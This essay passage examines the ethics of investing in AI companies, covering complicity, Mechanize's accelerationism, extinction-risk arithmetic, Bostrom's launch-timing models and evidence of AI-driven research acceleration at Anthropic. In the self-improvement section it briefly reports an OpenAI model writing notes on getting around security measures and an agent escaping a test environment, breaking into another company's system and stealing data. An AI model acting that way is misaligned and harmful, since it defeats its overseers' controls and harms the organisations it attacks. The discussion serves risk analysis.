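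Jonathan Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, took the excuse more seriously than Williams did. His 1975 paper on acts that seem to make no difference, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), begins with a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover notes that one could always find someone to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so the excuse, if valid, would justify almost anything.

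Glover separates cases like elections, where one vote either decides the result or changes nothing, from cases where harm builds up gradually. He illustrates the second kind with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. When they begin to feel guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. If a hundred similar acts together do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

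A funding round has features of both. If 200 equal investors together bring dangerous AI forward by 100 days, each is responsible for half a day on Glover's principle, although nobody could detect it. But if 50 more investors are waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the first 50 refusals change nothing. The company raises less money only if more than 50 investors refuse, so an investor can affect the amount raised only as part of a group that large. Ellen's argument depends on such a group, and Tallinn's reply amounts to saying that the safety community was never big enough to form one.

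People often answer the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway by asking "what if everyone did that?" Glover didn't think this helped because, as the philosopher David Lyons had pointed out, the act has to be described in full. If every scientist accepted a weapons job only when an equally able person would otherwise take it, the weapons would still arrive at the same time. Versions of the question that leave out what others will do can lead to dangerous conclusions, such as that one country in a nuclear stand-off should disarm alone.

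Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do more useful work instead, which the others competing for the job probably wouldn't do. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what his colleagues think is acceptable, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and privately disapproves, he may get used to deceiving people or come to despise himself. Some side effects also grow in what Glover called a spiral, as when people abandon a currency and its falling popularity persuades others to abandon it too.

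Most of this applies to investors. Someone who turns down a seed round can still hedge with listed shares. The effect on other people's opinions depends on who is refusing. Glover's example was Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have attracted attention when most people's would not. An unknown engineer who invested in Discovery Loop could argue that nobody would have noticed his absence, but Hinton could not. Neither could Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, or Vint Cerf, one of the creators of the internet, who also invested, according to Inc. Russia.

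Glover accepted that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) also describes a problem Glover raised near the end of his paper. If everyone believed that a bad act is permissible when it makes no difference, people would use this to excuse terrible behaviour, and they would often be wrong about the difference they made. So the belief might be true and still do harm once it spread. "Invest if others would anyway, and give the profits away" has the same weakness, because investors must estimate their own importance honestly when they stand to make a lot of money if the estimate is low.

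Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a third approach in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They judge complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper knew, how freely the helper chose, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's aims. Being replaceable is not a complete defence on their account, because help can count as complicity even when the wrong would have happened without it, provided the help could have been essential in some realistic course of events.

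This account gives mixed results for a small investor whose money others would have replaced. Their contribution is minor, though larger in a seed round than on the stock market. But a safety-minded investor who has publicly warned of extinction can't plead ignorance, which makes them more culpable than an ordinary fund manager who thinks fears of AI are nonsense and may only be careless. They also want the company to grow, because their donations depend on its growth. These judgments assume that building the company is wrong, which accelerationists deny and many safety-minded investors doubt.

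Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can sometimes be justified. One of their examples is the aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. The agencies helped the killers, but leaving would have abandoned everyone else in the camps. An investor could defend a stake in an AI company in the same way if the donations did enough good and there was no way to do that good with less complicity. The burden of proof is on the investor, and arguing that someone else would have invested instead meets only part of it.

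### When critics depend on the money

Dai's fear of becoming biased applies to organisations too. Some of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged will probably go to groups that test the company's models or propose rules for it. Critics compare this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute would find it hard to report that a drug had failed. On this view, an organisation is captured once its funding makes it harder to publish findings that threaten its funders, even if it has no such findings.

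This can happen without anyone giving an order. Donors who work at the same company share colleagues, information and advisers, and own the same stock, so many of them will probably like the same projects. This is one reason to expect, as Transformer does, that campaigns to halt AI development will get little of the money. Another is that people who think Anthropic shouldn't exist are unlikely to work there and have stock to give away.

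A similar bias can affect researchers before any donation arrives. In a thread that Leong started after three researchers left the forecasting group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, one commenter worried that optimists can easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds, while pessimists have fewer opportunities. The commenter argued that even if everyone is honest, this difference in rewards is "epistemically toxic", meaning that it damages a community's ability to find the truth.

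So far this is an argument from incentives, and there is little direct evidence that donations have changed what any safety group publishes. In 2026 one critic proposed ways to test it. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would concede if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Government institutes and foundations with no stake in AI already pay for some of this work. But the critic didn't know what share Anthropic money supplies now, and without that figure nobody can tell how fast the share is rising.

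Ellen asked Tallinn to publish a list of his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers considering joining would know what to watch for, and the public could hold managers to the list. Publishing it would take little effort, and the company's reaction would be informative, because a company that turned away an investor over such a list probably wanted the endorsement as well as the money. But investors who criticise a company may not be invited back, so anyone hoping to join the next round has a reason to keep the list mild. In a stronger version, suggested by the Anthropic employee's written grounds for resigning, investors would also state in advance what would make them sell.

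Recusal means that people with a financial interest stay out of a decision. A grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares, for example, would let colleagues decide on grants to groups that assess Anthropic or its rivals. This works when only a few people in an organisation have the conflict, but it does little when the whole endowment is in Anthropic shares, because the size of every grant depends on the share price, whoever approves it. Such a fund would do better to sell its shares before making grants, or to pass the money to a grantmaker with other sources of income.

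Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. If evaluators published how much of their income came from people with shares in AI companies, the critic's 40% test would have a starting figure. Readers of an evaluation would still have to guess whether the money had influenced it. METR avoids that doubt by refusing such money. But if other evaluators do the same, there will be less safety work that the investors' profits can fund, and independent testing of AI models is among the work that most needs funding.

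## The case for building faster

Accelerationists see faster AI progress mainly as a benefit, whereas Tallinn and Dai, who disagree about investing, both see it as a danger. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have defended the accelerationist view at length to people who worry about AI. They came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress, which Besiroglu helped found in 2022. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company to pursue what Besiroglu called the "full automation of all work".

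In the announcement, Barnett and colleagues measured the opportunity by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. They expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", and wanted the resulting abundance "as soon as possible".

### Mechanize's backers and critics

Mechanize's original announcement, reprinted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, named Jeff Dean as an investor more than a year before he founded Discovery Loop. By May 2026, Mechanize's website no longer listed him among its investors.

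It did include Marcus Abramovitch, a borderline case of a safety-minded investor. On Manifund, a site for charitable grants, he calls himself an effective altruist who is "earning to give" (making money in order to donate it) by running a cryptocurrency fund. Elsewhere he has written that he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely but still counts AI risk "among the most important things to work on".

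*Manifund's Falcon Fund*, the announcement of a grantmaking fund, credited Abramovitch with nudging Erdil to start Mechanize and offering the first investment. Abramovitch replied that Erdil was already starting the company. He said he had invested because he expected a good return, that the founders had no trouble raising money, and that his money replaced part of what another investor would have put in. He had recently given about $450,000 to animal welfare over five months, and said he would have given less without his stake in Mechanize.

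This is close to Tallinn's reasoning, except that the donations he mentioned went to animals. They may have done a lot of good, but they did nothing to offset any danger Mechanize added. The person who wrote the fund's announcement thinks the company is good for the world or at least neutral, which would leave little to offset. Abramovitch later appears to have gone to work there. He described the job as very important for AI safety but gave no details.

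The launch drew angry responses. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute praised the founders' earlier work but expected the automation of most jobs to be a huge loss for most people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the founders had no plan for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work that made them needed.

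A few people who worry about AI were more welcoming. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, hoped the company would steer effort towards specialised tools and away from general superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that he had hardly ever heard a company pitch a less specialised product. Ngo's reading fits the announcement better, since the founders wanted AI that could complete long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change priorities when something went wrong.

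Effective altruists also argued over whether the founders had betrayed anyone. Epoch had taken money from donors concerned about AI safety, and one commenter pointed out that its early-2023 appeal was meant to cover its work until September 2025. If the organisation's views changed during that period, donors may have funded something they wouldn't have chosen. But the founders had publicly criticised the usual arguments about AI danger for years, and Tao Lin, who had talked with all three, said they never seemed opposed to acceleration. Critics had good reason to think the founders were wrong, but much less reason to think they had hidden their views. The episode still damaged trust in Epoch.

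### What the company sold

Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and reward. Each environment simulates a piece of work, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. A model attempts the task, and the environment grades the result. The laboratory training the model uses the grade as a reward, so the model learns to do more of what scored well. Mechanize sold these environments to leading AI laboratories and trained no models itself.

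It began with software engineering. Some critics thought automating this work was even less defensible than automating other jobs, because AI that writes software can help build AI. Barnett replied that he doubted this would lead to runaway self-improvement, and that programmers earn a large and growing share of white-collar pay.

Mechanize was still small in August 2026, when Rocketlist's *Mechanize, Inc* listed 40 employees. It is uncertain who backed its $9.1 million seed round. SignalBase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round* names Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, while Distill Intelligence names Adam D'Angelo and two others. After Google's deal for the staff in September, at least some of the people who had supplied Google and competing laboratories worked for Google.

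### People who are alive today

In January 2026 Barnett said he wants faster AI mainly because he expects it to bring medical advances, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of goods to billions of people now living. On this view delay is harmful because people die while they wait. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch and stayed there, gave a personal version of the argument in 2025, saying it could matter a great deal to his older relatives whether AI-driven growth came in 10 years or 20.

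Barnett doesn't think this justifies every risk. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He thinks the chance that AI directly causes extinction is very low and that pausing would barely reduce it. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to become safer in the same way.

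That method works when people survive the failures they need to learn from. Crashes made aircraft safer because there were still engineers to study them and passengers to benefit. Deployment can still reveal a great deal about AI's ordinary faults, but nobody would be left to correct a failure that killed everyone.

The medical benefits may also lag behind the AI. Barnett argues that more medical research spending in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He uses the example to explain why medical AI alone won't cure ageing and why he wants general AI that can do many kinds of work. But it also suggests that factories, hospitals and clinical trials could delay cures even with very capable AI. If AI arrives a year sooner but the cures arrive only six months sooner, half of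 the benefit is lost.

The prosperity also might not reach everyone. According to Dyos, Besiroglu argued that wages would rise in jobs that AI couldn't do, and that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare. But if the company achieves its aim of full automation, few such jobs would remain. Barnett expects AI to create so much wealth that charity, welfare and family support could easily provide for everyone. One critic replied that people whose labour is worthless have lost much of their bargaining power, so whoever controls the wealth has less reason to keep trading with them.

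### How much extinction risk a year is worth

Barnett's two examples leave a wide gap between them. Simple arithmetic can narrow it. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI prevents every death once it arrives, and that someone makes it arrive a year sooner. That saves 60 million people. Each percentage point of added extinction risk costs 82 million lives on average, so the speed-up breaks even at 60 ÷ 82, or about 0.7 percentage points. In general, the break-even added risk is:

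s × y × 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion

Here, s is the share of deaths that AI prevents and y is the number of years gained. If AI prevents half of all deaths, a one-year speed-up justifies at most about 0.4 percentage points of added risk.

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 from everyone, the break-even would fall to about 0.2 points. But if AI ended ageing and gave everyone the same very long life, the break-even would return to 0.7 points, however long that life was, because extinction would take those extra years from 8.2 billion people while the speed-up would secure them for only 60 million.

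| What counts | Added risk at which a one-year speed-up breaks even |
|---|---|
| Present lives, with every death prevented | 0.73 percentage points |
| Present lives, with half of deaths prevented | 0.37 |
| Years of life: 10 for each person saved, 40 for each person lost | 0.18 |
| Years of life, with equally long lives for everyone | 0.73 |
| Present lives and one future generation of the same size | 0.37 |
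| Present lives and 100 billion future people | 0.06 |

The table leaves out prosperity, which matters to Barnett's case. Suppose AI made everyone's life twice as good but no longer. A year's head start would add the equivalent of one ordinary year per person, while extinction would take away 40 years, each worth two ordinary ones. Counting prosperity alone, the speed-up would break even if it raised the risk of extinction by 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25 percentage points. If people lived for many centuries, though, one better year would be a tiny part of what everyone stood to lose.

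If only people alive today count, Barnett is right about both of his examples. Ten percentage points of risk is far too much to accept to avoid a one-year delay, but avoiding a ten-year delay could justify up to about 7 points if AI prevented every death. His estimate that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay is high, since the number at today's rate is about 600 million. Sevilla once said that he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, which also fits this way of counting because almost everyone now alive would die during the wait.

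The same arithmetic can favor waiting if AI is moderately dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 10% and another year of safety work would cut that risk by a tenth, waiting would lower it by one percentage point. In expectation, that would save more lives than building AI a year sooner, even if AI could prevent every death. The main disagreement is therefore about how much safer AI would become in a year, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

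A single startup would probably change the timing by much less than a year. If Mechanize brought such AI forward by one day, it would save at most about 164,000 people, which would be worthwhile only if it added less than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction. Nobody has shown that Mechanize brought such AI forward by a day or that it added less risk than that.

The founders thought the added danger was small partly because they expected superintelligence to be far away. In 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil told Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host and an investor in their company, that they didn't expect AI able to do everything a remote worker can until 2040 to 2045. Zvi accepted that speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence were that distant, but argued that it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is near. The research AI was doing at Anthropic and OpenAI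 by September 2026 fits Zvi's expectations better than the founders'. However, the evidence comes from the two companies and doesn't show that superintelligence is close.

### Whether future people should count

Including future people changes the result more than any other choice in the table. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. If all of them counted equally, the break-even risk for a one-year speed-up would be less than one in a quadrillion.

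Barnett rejects this calculation. He points out that experts struggle to predict what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and that hardly anyone would accept a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits a billion years from now. He thinks AI policy should likewise weigh the effects people can predict with some confidence, which are mostly near-term.

Barnett doesn't seem to apply this rule evenly. He gives a lot of weight to cures and economic growth, though these are also forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The long-term effects of extinction are also easier to predict than those of most events. We don't know what people will want from housing in 2100, but we do know that nobody will be alive then if everyone dies in 2035.

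Barnett also argues that an AI able to kill everyone would probably survive them. AI systems might then build a civilisation of their own and spread through space, whereas an asteroid could leave a dead planet. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed but wouldn't leave the future uninhabited. He also thinks digital minds could be conscious and so matter morally. If their lives were worth as much as those of the humans they replaced, the future generations would drop out of the calculation and the break-even would go back to about 0.7 points.

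This answer depends on an open question about consciousness. It also assumes that the surviving systems would create something worth having, and their having killed everyone is some evidence against that. Someone who saw only a 1% chance that the AI civilisation would be worthless would still have to count 1% of 10²³ human lives as at stake, which is far more than the present population. Barnett would refuse to multiply such small chances by such large numbers. Many people share his reluctance, but they can still care about their grandchildren, and counting one more generation halves the break-even figure.

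### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom has since worked out what follows if only people now alive count, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, he supposes, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

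(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is compatible with the 0.7 points above because the two figures apply to different choices. A patient who can only have surgery now or never may sensibly accept terrible odds, but one who can wait a year for a better surgeon should accept much less extra risk, because the operation will probably still be available. Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to give up advanced AI for ever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

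His later models therefore treat the launch date as a choice. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the danger, but people go on dying in the meantime. When the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. The best delay grows with the risk but mostly stays below ten years. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and very fast progress also favours one because a short wait is enough. The best delay is generally longer for people who value distant years less or are averse to gambling with their lives, although with a large enough improvement in the quality of life, valuing distant years less can shorten the delay instead.

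One of Bostrom's simplifications exaggerates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, his model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.7% of people actually die each year, since most die late in life. Under his assumptions, launching a year sooner would justify up to about 2.4 percentage points of added risk, more than three times what the actual death rate would justify. Correcting this would favour somewhat longer waits. It might not change his results dramatically, because when he tested a much larger fall in the death rate, the best pauses lengthened only moderately under his standard 3% discount rate.

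Bostrom also separates the time before researchers build AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, with very rapid gains for some weeks or months and good progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide release. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

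This gives Mechanize less support than it seems to. Bostrom thinks a small change in the length of the final pause probably matters more than a small change in the date AGI arrives. A company that sells training environments to several competing laboratories may help them all reach AGI sooner, but it doesn't help any of them pause. It could even make pausing harder if the laboratories reach AGI closer together.

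People would also disagree about the best launch date. Someone old, ill or very poor has more to gain from an early launch than someone young and comfortable, so Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours more speed. This is awkward for safety-minded investors, who tend to be rich enough to wait. But having the most to gain from a gamble doesn't give someone the right to make it for everyone else, and the question of who should decide is outside the model's scope.

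An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. In both models, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whose interests count.

Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the note that opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that he set aside the question of how to minimise extinction risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He has also said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

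Another critic thought that the ethical assumption almost determined the answer, and argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for ever. Bostrom replied that philosophers often explore what follows from a single position, and that his earlier papers had done so for the view that counts all future people. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of an accelerationist who quotes its conclusions without its assumptions.

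### If automation is coming anyway

Mechanize's founders also argue that full automation is inevitable, whatever any one company does. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, they call the wish to delay it "understandable but ultimately misguided" and conclude that it would be better to "accelerate, rather than delay, the inevitable".

There is good evidence that if Mechanize had never existed, the laboratories could still have bought much the same environments from others. *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’* (Lazarus, 2026) described a rival whose single funding round was more than four times the size of Mechanize's. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Mercor, which pays human experts to write and check tasks for AI, was buying that rival and was in early talks at a valuation of about $20 billion.

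But this also weakens the founders' case for starting the company. If rivals would have delivered the same environments on the same day, Mechanize saved no lives by hurrying. To claim credit for faster cures, the founders must believe that a company can change when automation arrives, even if it can't change whether it arrives. That belief is also enough for their critics to object to hurrying, because they think researchers could use an extra year to make AI safer and governments could use it to write rules.

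Kulveit made a more personal objection, contrasting the 2025 essay on inevitability with what Barnett had written in 2023. Barnett had then described a future in which AI takes over nearly all work, people hand it control, and its values drift until it stops obeying them. He called this "somewhat likely" and very bad, and said he wasn't sure what to do about it, but he thought people might use AI to see the danger coming and act in time. Kulveit said the 2025 essay left out these reasons for thinking the outcome could be avoided. He took the change as a sign that people who do harmful work find clever justifications for it.

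Barnett answered that his views had changed less than Kulveit supposed. He said he should have distinguished AI taking power by force, which he still thinks would be bad, from people handing it over through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. Another participant pointed out that the founders held similar views well before they started the company, so the business probably didn't create their beliefs, though running it may have made them harder to revise. Neither possibility bears on whether automation is inevitable. Kulveit's point about coordination is better, because Barnett once described a plausible way to change the outcome, and the passage defending acceleration doesn't show that it would fail.

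### Building early to avoid a later jump

Some accelerationists think delay would make AI more dangerous. If governments stopped AI research for ten years while factories kept making better chips, developers could use all of the new computing power at once when research resumed, and AI might improve in months by as much as it would otherwise have improved in years. People in the field call this unused capacity an overhang. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the risk of an overhang as a reason to prefer building AGI sooner.

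A version of this argument could apply to Mechanize. In 2025, AI models could reason well for their price but often failed at long tasks. If laboratories had kept improving only the reasoning, someone might later have fixed the weakness at long tasks and suddenly turned large numbers of chatbots into capable workers. Training environments let the two abilities grow together, so people see the effects earlier and have time to adapt. This fits Barnett's belief that societies learn to handle a technology by using it.

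The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that stops research but lets chip production continue. It is weaker against a pause that covers both, and weaker still as a reason to start a company in a boom. AI laboratories, including Anthropic, spend much of the revenue from successful products on chips. A startup that makes AI more useful may therefore reduce the existing overhang while helping to fund a larger one.

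Ngo objected that Mechanize was pushing directly towards the ability to act independently over long periods, which he expected to be the last part of AGI to arrive. If he is right, the lack of this ability was holding back the most dangerous systems, and developing it early leaves people less time to prepare. Accelerationists are right that adapting to AI gradually is easier than adapting all at once. But as one commenter pointed out to Barnett, this is a reason to want steady progress and doesn't explain why progress should speed up.

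## Whether a company built around self-improving AI adds to the danger

People have more time to adapt when AI improves steadily. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, each advance may come sooner than the one before, leaving less time to adapt. The objection to funding a company like Recursive Superintelligence or Discovery Loop assumes that self-improvement is dangerous, that it is near, and that a small company devoted to it adds risk beyond what the large laboratories already create. Someone could accept the first two assumptions and still not worry about a startup with 43 employees, because Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing the same goal with far more computing power.

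### Why self-improvement could be dangerous

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks the main danger is speed. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he guessed that the top researchers behind today's biggest advances might number only in the "double digits". If AI could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Research based on interviews with people in the field suggested that progress might then go 2 to 20 times as fast, and Davidson thinks capabilities could leap a thousandfold within a year. The most dangerous systems would arrive during the fastest period, when he thinks going slowly matters most.

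If a thorough safety test takes three months and a new model arrives every six months, the testers finish in time to influence the next one. But if a new model arrives every six weeks, two more exist by the time they finish, and the model still being tested may have helped build both.

Another danger comes from the access that AI needs to do research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research agents already have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

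An agent might also cause trouble without an attacker. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff found notes in which one of the company's models described how future versions could get around security measures. Schlak also cites a better-documented case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data, and that nobody had discovered this for several days.

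Insider access is a problem at today's level of automation. The danger from speed depends on how strongly each improvement feeds the next.

### How the feedback works

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all of the company's research and the company never buys another chip. The feedback then works like this:

1. AI researchers find better algorithms, which double software efficiency.
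2. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.
3. The larger workforce gets through twice as much research each month.
4. The next doubling of efficiency needs more research than the last, because the easier improvements are gone.

Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The number r captures this. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice the size does it, so:

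next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.6 times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in about 21% less time. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research, so twice as many researchers take about 35% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in each case.

| r | First four doubling times, in months | Doublings completed in two years | Total gain in efficiency |
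|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 7 | 128 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 2 | 4 times |

If r stayed at 1.5 forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 29 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point, and the danger depends on how much AI improves before then. Even with r at 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, the company would get four times as much out of the same chips after two years.

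Nobody can measure r for fully automated research, because no laboratory is known to have it. Estimates have to come from research that people did, and AI systems doing research may have different strengths from people.

Limited computing power weakens the feedback. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, so doubling their number doesn't double the research if they all share the same machines. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of research by 2^a instead of by 2. If a is 1, there is no bottleneck, and if a is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if a × r is more than 1. With r at 1.5 and a at 0.5, a six-month doubling is followed by one of about 6.7 months, so the explosion doesn't start.

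Better algorithms can also let experiments run on less compute, which would raise a. Real companies also buy new chips, which add research effort from outside the feedback loop, so progress can accelerate for years even when the feedback alone would fade.

People are a bottleneck too. If they still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI gets, and if they do half, it can never go more than twice as fast. Some of this human work will remain only because AI can't do it yet. A cautious company would keep some on purpose, such as reviewing the changes its agents make, but competition gives every company a reason to drop the work it could hand to AI.

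### How near it is

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can check only part of it. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the study's design and limits.

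The estimate varies with the method:

- On a composite of benchmark scores, the models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*
- Across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9.
- When the analysis includes other companies' models, the figure falls to 1.4.
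- METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, was about 2, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

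Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80% figure. It helps a little that METR had not expected a large acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

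The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores less dramatically. Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, progress is about 1.4 times the earlier pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic didn't redact. That may well be true, but readers can't see the rest of the evidence. Mowshowitz replies more usefully that three newer internal models kept up the faster pace after Mythos, so a single jump no longer fits the scores.

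Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of this, and the answers came from informal polls and interviews. But even if the number were right, research could still be going only twice as fast. That would happen if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone. The remaining 45% would be the bottleneck, and a faster AI would hardly help until it could do some of that work too.

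Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents help its researchers. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If that code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher could do. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

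AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method, such as the one behind these models, can raise the pace for a while without starting a loop of self-improvement.

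### What AI still can't do in research

Sarma and colleagues found that several leading laboratories have AI write most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. They also found no systematic reporting of how much research the laboratories have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development.

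Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and then joined OpenAI, told Schlak that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve. He thinks "the real gap" is verification, because AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers still check AI-written code line by line because too much of it doesn't work. If a system can't tell a good change from a bad one, self-improvement may stop after one round.

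These limits may not last long. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision, up from almost nothing earlier in the year. Rodriguez reports that Claude doesn't yet do major research on its own, but that Anthropic's researchers see early signs of this in several parts of the training process.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He pointed to its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and to its warning that the pace could by default increase further. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas, and saw nothing likely to prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well.

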